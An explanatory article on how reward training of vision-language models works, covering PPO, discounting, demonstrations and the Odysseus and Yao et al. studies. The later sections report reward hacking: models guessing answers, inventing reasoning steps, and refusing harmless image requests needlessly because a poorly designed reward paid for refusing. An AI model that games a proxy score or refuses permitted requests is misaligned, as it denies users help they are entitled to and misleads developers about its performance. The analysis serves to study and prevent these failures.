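# Why reward training of vision-language models can favour short-term scores and damage other abilities when demonstrations are biased

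## How a vision-language model learns from rewards and from demonstrations

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. The text can answer a question about a picture, or it can name an action, such as a button to press or a card to play, which an ordinary program then carries out. A VLM used to choose actions is called an agent. Developers train agents in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for actions that turn out well. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce examples of good behaviour. When the examples are actions, SFT is also called behaviour cloning (BC). Many systems use both methods, and the combination can leave a model with a higher score on its training task but weaker abilities elsewhere.

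### One turn of a card game

In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a VLM on several small games. The hardest card game was Points24. The screen shows four playing cards with a formula beneath them, which starts empty. The player has to build a formula that uses each card exactly once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings count as ten. Each turn, the player chooses one symbol to add: a number from 1 to 10, an arithmetic operator, a bracket or the equals sign. A legal symbol earns 0. An illegal one, such as a number not on the table or a card already used, earns −1 and leaves the formula unchanged. The equals sign ends the game and earns +10 if the formula makes 24, or −1 if it does not. The game also stops after 20 turns. Some hands have no solution.

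Suppose the cards are a 2, a 10 and two aces, and the formula so far reads "(2". The model receives the image and a text prompt that gives the rules, the current formula and the required reply format. It then writes out the cards it recognises, a line of reasoning (since (2+10)*(1+1) makes 24, a plus sign should come next) and the action, "+". A program searches the reply for the action and passes it to the game. The game appends the plus sign, returns a reward of 0 and draws the next image. If the program finds no usable action, it picks one at random.

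The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, have not changed at this point. The training program stores the turn and keeps playing. In the Points24 runs of Zhai and colleagues, it gathered 1,024 turns on each of four graphics processors before changing any weights.

The update needs a few definitions. The policy, written π_θ(a|s), is the probability that a model with weights θ produces output a in situation s. One game from deal to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given turn onward, with later rewards counting for less:

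$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward at turn t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The solution above takes twelve symbols, so the +10 arrives eleven turns after the first move. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used γ = 0.9 for the same game. With that value, the +10 contributes 10 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3.1, to the return at the first move.

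Rewards alone give poor guidance about single moves, because nearly every good move in Points24 earns exactly 0. PPO-style training therefore adds a critic, a learned estimate V(s) of the return still to come from situation s. In the system of Zhai and colleagues the critic is a small three-layer network that reads the VLM's internal activations. The difference between how a move turned out and what the critic predicted is the advantage. Its simplest estimate looks one turn ahead:

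$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic assigns the current position a value of 2. If the model tries to play a card twice, it loses a point and the position stays the same, so the advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −1.2. If it plays a legal symbol that leads to a position worth 5, the advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = +2.5, even though the move earned no reward. Practical systems combine this estimate with others that cover more future steps. With or without those other estimates, a good opening move gets credit before the game ends only to the extent that the critic has learned to assign a high value to the position it leads to.

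### The PPO update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) turns these advantages into a change of weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, defined the quantity that each update tries to increase:

$$J_{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

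E_t is an average over the stored turns, and π_old is the policy that played them. The ratio ρ_t measures how much likelier the same output has become since then, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. For example, let ε be 0.2 and suppose the model played "+" with probability 0.50. If the advantage was positive, the objective rises until that probability reaches 0.60 and then stays flat. If the advantage was negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.40 and then stays flat. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms allows the model to recover from an update in the wrong direction. If the probability of a good move has dropped, no clipping applies, and the next update can still raise it.

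Playing games is slow, so PPO makes several passes over each batch (four, in the VLM work above). Without some limit on how much the policy changes, repeated passes over the same data can ruin it. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with no limit averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended far worse than random.

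Clipping, however, doesn't strictly limit how far a probability can move. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that it only limits the incentive to change the probability. Because all outputs share the same weights, an update that raises one output's probability can push another's past its limit. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) found ratios of new to old probability above 4 on almost all its test tasks, despite a nominal ceiling of 1.2.

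A second gap matters more for what a model loses in training: PPO restrains how fast the policy moves within a round, but it doesn't bound how far the policy ends up from where it began. At the end of every round the new policy becomes π_old, and the next round measures changes from there. An output that starts at a probability of 1% and grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of twenty rounds ends at 38% without breaking the limit in any round. If the steps are small enough, the clip never takes effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study, shows for a simplified model of training that clipping then leaves the overall course of learning unchanged to a first approximation.

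Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is similar to PPO but has no critic. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the others in the group. It can also use PPO's clipped ratio, in which case many small updates can still add up to a large change in the model.

### Copying demonstrations

Behaviour cloning needs neither rewards nor a critic. It needs a set D of demonstrations, each one a situation s paired with the action a* that the demonstrator took, and it minimises

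$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^*|s)\right]$$

The loss is small when the model gives the demonstrated action a high probability. It is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. The loss does not depend on whether the action was good, so training pushes the model to imitate bad demonstrated actions as strongly as good ones.

Demonstrations can be used before reward training or during it. Zhai and colleagues generated 50,000 worked examples of Points24 with a solver program, fine-tuned the model on them for one pass, and then switched to reward training with PPO. After the switch, the demonstrations no longer affect training directly. They still determine the model's starting point, and therefore which moves it is likely to try, but rewards can in principle train away any habit it learned from them.

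Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, kept the demonstrations in play during reward training. Their model was a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a VLM adapted to output robot commands. Each update minimised a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta L_{\text{BC}}, \qquad L_{\text{PPO}} = -J_{\text{clip}}$$

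The minus sign turns PPO's objective, which training should maximize, into a loss to minimize. The number β sets how much imitation counts relative to reward. While β is above zero, each update balances the two, so training still encourages the model to copy a habit in the demonstrations even when the rewards discourage it. In this study, β stayed constant for the first 100,000 steps and then shrank to zero by step 300,000.

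The timing of the cloning made a difference. After a million steps, PPO that only started from a fully cloned model succeeded on 87% of familiar test episodes and 69% of unfamiliar ones, while PPO with the cloning loss added during training reached 91% and 74%. Each method had only one or two training runs, so the gap is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat "trained with demonstrations" as a single condition.

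Demonstrations can also be generated during training. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, correct their agent's written reasoning at each turn, and trained the agent to reproduce the corrections. They wanted to prevent thought collapse, in which reasoning decays into repeated text that no longer depends on what the model sees. The corrections covered situations the agent had reached through its own play, which a fixed file of expert games may not contain.

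### Staying near the old model

Since clipping sets no bound on total drift, many systems add a penalty that compares the model with a fixed reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy saved before reward training. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the version that Poyarkov and colleagues used, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}\right]$$

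and it joins the PPO loss with a weight of its own, just as the cloning loss did. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when the trained model has almost stopped producing something the reference produces often. Other systems swap the two policies, which chiefly penalises outputs that the reference would hardly ever give. In both forms the comparison point stays put, so drift that builds up over many rounds costs more and more.

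*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent systems leave out such a penalty. When the penalty is used, it keeps the model close to the reference model's behaviour, good or bad. In the robot study, the reference model was produced by cloning, so staying close to it also meant staying close to the demonstrations.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts training in a different place, the weights themselves. A large model stores most of what it has learned in big matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds a correction built from two thin ones:

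$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training adjusts only A and B. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales their effect. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W and r = 128, the value used in the Points24 experiments, A and B together hold about one sixteenth as many numbers as W. Deleting them restores the original model exactly. LoRA limits the kinds of change that training can make but not their size, so the model's behaviour can still change a great deal while A and B are in place.

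### RL4VLM and the weight on reasoning

RL4VLM, a framework by Zhai and colleagues, was an early demonstration that PPO can train a whole VLM on multi-step tasks. The base model was LLaVA, an open model with about seven billion weights. The framework used PPO with LoRA to adjust the vision encoder, the language model and the layers that connect them.

Applying PPO to written output raised a problem that older game-playing programs never had. PPO needs the probability of an action, but a VLM produces a paragraph of reasoning with the action at the end. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that make it up, and most of those tokens belong to the reasoning. In Points24 the log-probability of the reasoning averaged −37.6, while that of the action rounded to 0.0. Left alone, the PPO ratio would have tracked the wording of the reasoning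 and almost nothing else. RL4VLM therefore shrinks the reasoning's share by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a|s) \leftarrow \lambda \log \pi_\theta(\text{reasoning}|s) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{action}|s, \text{reasoning})$$

λ was 0.5 for the card games and 0.2 for ALFWorld, a household simulator. On NumberLine, a simple game of stepping a number up or down to a target, training failed when λ was 0.7 or more, or 0.1 or less. Success on NumberLine peaked at 89.4% with reasoning and only 26.9% without it. The reward in this design depends only on the action, so muddled reasoning that happens to end in a good move gets the same credit as sound reasoning.

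Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, later reran RL4VLM in a simulated room and found that the best λ depended on the model. One model did best at 0.35, but another averaged only 55% success at that value, with results that varied widely between runs, and reached 82% at 0.5. Their own method drops λ, applies PPO to each token separately and has the critic make one estimate per turn. It reached 98% and 93% success on the two models.

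RL4VLM raised success rates on the three shorter card games, from 24.8% to 89.4% on NumberLine, from 23.0% to 50.0% on EZPoints (a two-card version of Points24 with a target of 12) and from 23.1% to 40.2% on blackjack. The same method did not help on the longer game, Points24, where success went from 2.6% to 2.3%.

### Three claims to test

Results like that one suggest a general account of reward training and its side effects. That account combines three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

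First, rewards can lead a model to favour short-term scores. A model new to Points24 can receive the −1 penalty for an illegal symbol on any turn but almost never receives the +10 reward, so training may teach it to avoid penalties but not to make 24.

The second is that demonstrations can be biased, meaning that they differ systematically from good behaviour and the model copies the difference. Even the solver's 50,000 flawless examples have a gap of this sort, because they all use hands that can make 24. They don't show the model what to do with hands that can't, which also occur in the real game.

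The third is that abilities outside the task can suffer. A model trained on cards may lose its earlier ability to describe a photograph or read a chart, and no term in L_PPO + βL_BC measures that loss. A KL penalty helps only indirectly, because training usually computes it on situations from the task itself, which include no photographs or charts.

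## Why the update can favour rewards that come soon

PPO's return adds up every reward until the end of the episode, and its clipped objective treats an advantage of +2 the same way whether the reward behind it came at once or a hundred turns later. A model trained with PPO can still learn to favour rewards that come soon, because developers make three choices that shape the advantage. They choose a discount factor, which deliberately shrinks late rewards. They choose how to estimate the advantage, and a poor estimate can lose the link between an early action and a late reward. They also choose the reward itself, which sometimes measures only the progress made on the current turn.

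Each problem needs its own remedy. A better critic can't undo a low discount factor, and neither a better critic nor a higher discount factor helps if the reward leaves out something that matters.

An agent might have to choose between option A, which gives a reward of +1 immediately and nothing afterwards, and option B, which gives nothing for 100 turns and then +10. B's total score is ten times higher.

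### Discounting

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, B's +10 is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.66, at the moment of choice, so B still wins. With γ = 0.95, it is worth about 0.06, and A wins easily. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.977.

When γ is 0.95, choosing A and taking the +1 is the best choice under the goal the agent's developers set. More training or a better critic would only make the agent choose A more reliably.

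A common rule of thumb is that rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) turns away have little influence. This limit is 100 turns for γ = 0.99, 20 turns for 0.95, and 10 turns for 0.9, the value Wei and colleagues chose for Points24.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats the undiscounted total reward as the goal and the discount factor γ as a way to reduce noise. Rewards a hundred turns away depend on luck and on all the moves in between, so one episode gives weak evidence about any single move. Shrinking the distant rewards makes the estimate steadier, but it also makes it wrong in a consistent direction, even if the critic is perfect.

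### Credit for delayed rewards

The second source of short-sightedness lies in the advantage estimate. Let δ_t stand for the one-turn estimate from the card-game example: the reward, plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the current one. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed and that most PPO systems use, adds up these one-turn terms over the rest of the episode, with less weight on later ones:

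$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

This λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ that RL4VLM applies to reasoning tokens. At λ = 0, only the one-turn estimate remains. At λ = 1, most of the terms cancel, leaving the discounted return the agent received minus the critic's prediction V(s_t).

If γ is 0.99, λ is 0.95 and the critic predicts 0 everywhere, as an untrained critic roughly might, every δ is just the reward on that turn. A gets an advantage of 1. The +10 for B is weighted by (0.99 × 0.95)¹⁰⁰, about 0.002, so B gets an advantage of about 0.02. PPO would push A up about 46 times as hard as B. If the training program also subtracts the batch average from the advantages, as many do, B's advantage turns negative and the update makes B, the better option, less likely.

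An accurate critic reverses this. The position just after choosing B is worth 10 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 3.70, so the first term for B is 0 + 0.99 × 3.70 − V(s_t) = 3.66 − V(s_t). The later terms are all zero because the rewards match the predictions, so the value of λ no longer matters. For A, the advantage is 1 − V(s_t). If the policy currently picks each option half the time, V(s_t) is 2.33, and the advantages are +1.33 for B and −1.33 for A.

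Real critics fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the critic predicts 0 for the first d positions after the agent chooses B and the correct value from then on. Working through the sum, the credit for B before subtracting V(s_t) is

$$10\,\gamma^{100}\,\lambda^{d}$$

| Critic's predictions after the agent chooses B | Credit for B | Credit for A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the first position | 3.66 | 1 |
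| 0 for 25 positions, then correct | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0 for 50 positions, then correct | 0.28 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0.02 | 1 |

So the critic has to assign B's path a high value within about 25 turns. The discount γ¹⁰⁰ applies in every row, but a better critic can remove the factor λ^d.

Setting λ to 1 removes it too, whatever the critic predicts, but the noise returns. In experiments by Schulman and colleagues, intermediate values usually worked best. The best results for balancing a pole on a cart came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged walker, they came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The walker earned reward for forward speed at every step, though, so the task didn't involve a long delay before a single reward.

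In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the other extreme, removing both discounts, on a robot model. They trained OpenVLA, an open VLA with a seven-billion-weight language model, to pick up an object in simulation and put it on a plate. One version of PPO used GAE in the usual way, and another set both γ and λ to 1, which had helped in earlier work on language models. They reported the comparison only as training curves from two runs per method, and their written conclusions concern other algorithms, so the test doesn't settle whether removing both discounts helps a robot model.

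No choice of γ or λ helps if the policy never reaches the +10. The critic learns from the returns that the policy has obtained, so without the +10 it has no data that would lead it to predict anything but 0 along the way. This is close to the situation in Points24, where PPO brought no improvement.

### Critics that count turns

For a VLM, the effect of discounting also depends on whether a step is a token or a turn. A reply with reasoning may contain 200 tokens, so discounting by 0.99 per token instead of per turn would shrink a reward one turn away to 13% of its value. Several recent systems avoid this by having the critic make one prediction per turn.

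One of these is VL-DAC (Vision-Language Decoupled Actor-Critic), Bredis and colleagues' alternative to RL4VLM. It computes GAE over turns and gives every token in a reply that turn's advantage. The critic trains alone at first, which reduces the risk of basing early policy updates on meaningless predictions. Training also keeps the critic's errors from altering the VLM's own weights. In a simulated room, adding either of these last two measures, or a KL penalty, made RL4VLM learn faster and vary less between runs.

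Bredis and colleagues compared VL-DAC with LOOP, which has no critic. LOOP plays several episodes, compares each episode's total reward with those of the others, and gives every token in an episode the same score. LOOP would rank A and B correctly, since 10 is more than 1, but it gives one good decision and 99 irrelevant ones the same credit. On four navigation tasks with rare rewards, LOOP stopped improving after 15,000 to 30,000 steps, while VL-DAC continued to improve. An earlier version of the paper reported that VL-DAC led by up to 34 percentage points. LOOP ran with the settings its developers recommend, so the test compares two complete methods and doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

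Bredis and colleagues report that even with the critic, VL-DAC struggles when rewards are very rare, and that one of the four navigation tasks, which requires memory and planning, remained hard.

They also checked for side effects by testing the model on nine general tests of image and video understanding after training it in a household simulator or on either of two navigation tasks. On the eight tests scored in percentages, no score changed by a full point. On BALROG, a set of video-game tests, the score of the model trained in the household simulator rose from 3.9% to 6.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

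The robot study by Liu and colleagues also supports using a critic. PPO, which has one, consistently beat GRPO, even when every episode in a GRPO group began from the same position. PPO also beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse episodes. Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's estimates become unstable because each robot action changes the situation for the next one, and that DPO suffered partly because rare rewards make it hard to tell which of two episodes is better. They did not test either explanation separately.

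### Odysseus and a reward for moving right

The third source of short-sightedness is the reward itself. The clearest example is in *Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open VLM, to play *Super Mario Land*. In this Game Boy platform game, the player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies and gaps. An episode often lasts more than 100 turns, compared with roughly 5 to 30 in the household and puzzle games common in earlier work on VLM agents.

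Each turn, the model receives the current screen and a fixed prompt. It describes the screen, reasons about it, and names up to two buttons to press. The reward is the distance Mario moved on that turn:

$$r_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$$

Here x is Mario's horizontal position, which the training program reads from the game's memory. Moving right earns points and moving left loses them, so the model gets useful feedback on almost every turn, unlike in Points24.

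The critic is a small image-processing network, separate from the VLM, that takes only the screen as input and predicts the discounted return once per turn. The advantage is the actual discounted return minus this prediction, which is GAE with λ = 1, so an inaccurate critic can't make this system short-sighted in the way described above. The discount factor of 0.95 can still make it short-sighted, because rewards more than about 20 turns ahead count for little in a game that lasts over 100 turns.

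Shi and colleagues first compared algorithms on one difficult stretch of the first level, where Mario has to jump a tall pipe while two enemies approach. They tested seven variants:

- PPO with the critic, with and without a filter that discards actions with negative advantages
- GRPO with one score for the whole episode, with and without the same filter
- GRPO with a reward for each turn, with and without the filter
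- Reinforce++, another method without a critic

PPO improved far more, and more steadily, than the methods without a critic. Of those methods, only GRPO with whole-episode scores improved noticeably. The filter made PPO more stable.

The most informative comparison is with Reinforce++, which used the same discounted returns as PPO but subtracted the average over the whole batch instead of a prediction for the current screen. With a batch average, an ordinary move on an easy stretch looks good and a skilful move in front of an enemy can look bad. The critic's prediction for each screen corrects for this. So the critic probably helped here by reducing noise in judging moves, since with λ = 1 it played no part in carrying distant rewards back to early turns.

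They also compared the VLM with a conventional game-playing network trained from scratch with PPO. Even after they cut that network's choices from 22 button combinations to eight sensible ones, it needed about twice as many samples as the VLM to reach a similar level.

The main experiment used the first five levels together for training. Before reward training, some models received light SFT on about 5,000 frames from two walkthrough videos. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the descriptions, reasoning and actions for these frames. Its actions were not always good, but this stage was mainly meant to teach those models to recognise what was on the screen.

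Training on several levels can also favour easy rewards. Mario survives longer on easy levels, so those levels supply more turns to each batch and dominate the update. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by sampling each level in inverse proportion to its average episode length.

The table shows the average distance over the five training levels (the maximum is about 2,316) and scores on three general tests. MMMU contains college-level questions with images, MathVision contains mathematics problems with figures, and RealWorldQA contains questions about everyday scenes.

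| Model | Average progress | MMMU | MathVision | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 270 | 69.0 | 54.6 | 71.1 |
| SFT only | 262 | 70.4 | 55.0 | 71.4 |
| Reward training only | 1,355 | 70.2 | 54.4 | 70.7 |
| SFT, then reward training | 1,512 | 70.8 | 53.5 | 71.1 |

For comparison, the best of the large general-purpose models they tested, GLM-4.6V, reached 513, and GPT-5.4 reached 310.

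SFT alone made no clear difference to progress, but reward training that started from the SFT model ended higher on all five levels than reward training without SFT. Its slightly longer run, 190 training steps instead of 175, may explain part of the gain. Even so, o3's imperfect actions didn't prevent reward training from finding better ones.

Scores on the three general tests show little sign of damage. The largest drop was about one point, on MathVision, and MMMU rose by nearly two. Shi and colleagues report no error ranges for these tests, so changes this small are hard to interpret. The lack of a broad collapse on these tests is still notable, because training used a narrow reward for tens of millions of turns, changed all of the model's weights rather than adding a small LoRA correction, and had no KL penalty in its stated objective.

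The improvement also carried over to new situations, though the gains were much smaller than the more than fivefold increase from the normal starting points. The final model got 32% further than the base model on average from 50 hand-picked positions in the training levels, and 42% further from 50 positions in five levels not used in reward training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a different game, the gain was 23%.

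### What a reward for distance could miss

The following points come from analysing the reward formula. Shi and colleagues measured how far Mario got and did not report whether the trained model neglected anything else.

The model is prompted to make progress, to collect coins and power-ups when it is safe, and eventually to rescue a princess. The reward covers only progress, so collecting coins adds nothing to it. A power-up can let Mario survive a hit, but it adds to the reward only through the extra distance it makes possible later. Death carries no penalty except the end of further progress.

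The discount makes late benefits of this kind hard to learn. Suppose Mario moves 10 units per turn and will die in 60 turns unless he first spends 10 turns fetching a power-up. Suppose also, generously, that the power-up would let him run forever. With γ = 0.95, ignoring it has a discounted value of 191 and fetching it has a value of 120, so the best policy is to run straight ahead and die. With γ = 0.99 and the same reward, the values are 453 and 904, so the best policy is to fetch the power-up. A higher discount factor would fix this example, but it would not make the model collect coins that never help Mario move right.

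A turn that includes a jump lasts 15 frames of the game, while any other turn lasts five. Because rewards are discounted once per turn, a running jump can cover up to about three times as much ground before the next discount. This gives the model a small incentive, unrelated to playing well, to jump where walking would do.

Distance is still a reasonable reward for a platform game, where most of the task is getting to the end. Rewards can also fail to match the goal for reasons other than timing.

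### Progress bonuses that keep the best policy

A bonus for progress gives the model useful early feedback, but the model may learn to pursue the bonus for its own sake. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which bonuses can be added to an existing reward without changing which policy is optimal.

Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, using a bicycle that has to reach a goal worth 100 points. The bicycle loses 1 point for every move. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so moving forward and then back gains 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle scores higher by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

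In a 1998 study by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm that Klassen quotes, a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

The remedy is to give every situation s a score Φ(s), called a potential, and to pay a bonus for the change in that score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a forward move gains 3 extra points and a backward move loses 3. Moving forward and then back therefore still loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added the extra points.

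The general proof is short. Adding up the discounted bonuses from turn t to the end of the episode at turn T, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^l F(s_{t+l}, s_{t+l+1}) = \gamma^{T-t}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s_t) remains. Actions from turn t onwards can't change that amount, so the bonus shifts the value of every option equally and the best policy stays the same. If the potential is not 0 at the end, the leftover term can reward the agent for ending in a particular place or at a particular time. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any bonus not of this form may change which policy is best.

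The guarantee holds for the discount factor in use. With γ = 0.95, an agent still does best by taking the +1 rather than waiting for the +10 in option B, because that was already the best policy before the bonus. PPO may still fail to find the best policy in a limited amount of training, although a good potential can make learning much faster.

GAE is closely related because, as Schulman and colleagues point out, each one-turn term δ is the original reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the critic's value V as the potential. If V is accurate, the whole expected benefit of an action shows up on the turn the agent takes it. This is why a good critic rescued option B. Immediate feedback is compatible with long-term goals when it reflects the long-term value of the new situation.

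The reward in Odysseus resembles a potential-based bonus because moving left loses as much reward as moving right gains, so Mario can't gain by running back and forth. But the theorem says that adding such a bonus to an original reward doesn't change which behaviour is best under that original reward. In Odysseus, distance is the entire reward, with no separate reward for coins or for finishing the level.

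A bonus without the guarantee may still do no harm. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a robot earned 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it on the plate, and they describe no deduction for dropping it. A short-sighted policy might have stopped after the grasp. After PPO, the robot held the object in 94.8% of test episodes in the training setting and placed it on the plate in 93.8%, so it almost always finished the task once it had grasped the object.

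## How the score can rise while the task is done worse

The distance reward in *Super Mario Land* at least measures real movement. No comparable measure exists for a model that answers questions about pictures. Its developers want correct answers based on what the picture shows, but they have to score many thousands of replies with little effort, so they usually write rules that check for a format, a keyword or a matching final answer. These rules produce a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the outcome the developers want. Reward hacking means raising that score in ways that don't serve the outcome.

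Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to lost information, because a proxy gives the same score to replies that differ in ways its designers care about. Suppose a geometry question has the answer 12. One reply reads the lengths off the diagram and calculates 12, while another guesses 12 from the wording of the question and makes up lengths to match. A program that compares only the final answer gives both replies full marks, so training reinforces both habits, with more reinforcement going to the one the model shows more often. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

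Images make the problem worse because it is harder to check a reply against a picture than against text. A few lines of code can compare two texts, but confirming that a reply describes a picture correctly takes a second vision model or a person, so many rewards leave visual claims unchecked. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists several results: models guess from the wording of the question, invent intermediate steps, or draw a box around an entire image because a large box is more likely to overlap the object they had to find.

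### A reward that favours refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, set up a task to observe this. The model receives an image and a request, and should help if the request is harmless and refuse if it is dangerous. They trained Qwen3-VL models in four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion weights, first with SFT on 2,439 examples and then with reward training using GRPO.

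The simplest of their three rewards, called outcome-only, depends mainly on the request's risk label and on whether the reply contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot":

| Request | Reply refuses | Reply answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A model that could always distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones would earn the most reward by refusing the dangerous ones and answering the rest. When a model can't reliably distinguish them, it earns more by refusing whenever it estimates the chance of danger at above one third. The basic training set held 415 harmless requests and 234 dangerous ones. On this set, refusing everything earns an average of +0.12 and answering everything earns −0.12, although nearly two thirds of the requests are harmless. On ambiguous requests, refusing always earns more, even though the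 reference replies answer them and add a short safety note.

The reward also doesn't measure the quality of an answer. Any reply to a harmless request gets +1.5 if it contains no refusal phrase, and a small penalty for each word makes a short, vague reply score slightly better than a full one.

The second reward, called answer-aware, adds a bonus of up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference reply. The bonus is 3√c, where c is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's reply. A stock refusal shares few words with a helpful answer, so refusing a harmless request now loses more points. This reward also removes the advantage of refusing ambiguous requests, but it still doesn't check anything against the image.

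To measure what the models had learned, Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as a judge. They gave it the image, the request, the risk label and the reference reply. The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's replies that the judge labelled as hacking, for example because they refused needlessly, ignored the question or were reduced to a short template. The table gives this rate for each reward, including a third that also checks for visual evidence by matching keywords.

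| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware plus visual keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but increasing size didn't stop replies from getting worse under the outcome-only reward. The judge also scored each trained model's replies from 0 to 10 alongside those of the SFT model it started from. Under the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's training score rose steadily while the judge's scores fell, ending 0.98 points below the SFT model's on average. At 32B, the average drop was still 0.64 points, and 54.9% of replies were worse than the SFT model's. The judge labelled only 18.3% of replies as hacking, so more than a third of all replies were worse without meeting its definition of hacking. A reward that doesn't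 measure answer quality could produce this decline.

With the answer-aware reward, the average score was 0.01 to 0.48 points higher than the SFT model's at every model size. But 26.4% of the 32B model's replies were worse than before.

When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests to both the training and test sets, the 2B model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. Some of that increase may come from a harder test, but the reward table alone gives good reason to expect more refusals.

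Every model was trained with LoRA, and the GRPO runs also included a KL penalty. Both limit how far training can change a model, but with these settings neither was enough to stop a badly designed reward from causing these failures.

### Did training create the failures?

A high hacking rate doesn't prove that reward training caused the hacking, because the SFT model might already have refused too often. Yao and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, the newly rewarded failure rate. It is the hacking rate among only those requests where the training reward scores the trained model's reply above the SFT model's reply:

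$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 replies as hacking, so the ordinary hacking rate is 40%. Suppose also that the reward went up on 50 of the 100 requests, and that 25 of those replies are hacks. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 50%. The reward went up for 63% of the hacks but only 42% of the acceptable replies. Whenever the newly rewarded failure rate exceeds the ordinary hacking rate, reward gains go disproportionately to hacks.

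Yao and colleagues found this pattern in both the 2B and 32B models, under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, though the gap was smaller with the answer-aware one. They conclude that training creates failures. The measure supports that conclusion but can't establish it alone, because it doesn't account for whether the SFT model's reply to the same request was also a hack. If training turned a long needless refusal into a short one that scored higher, the reply would count as newly rewarded even though the SFT model had also refused needlessly. The direct comparison with the SFT model is stronger evidence, because more than half of the 32B model's replies scored lower than the SFT replies they replaced, and failures that existed before training can't explain that drop.

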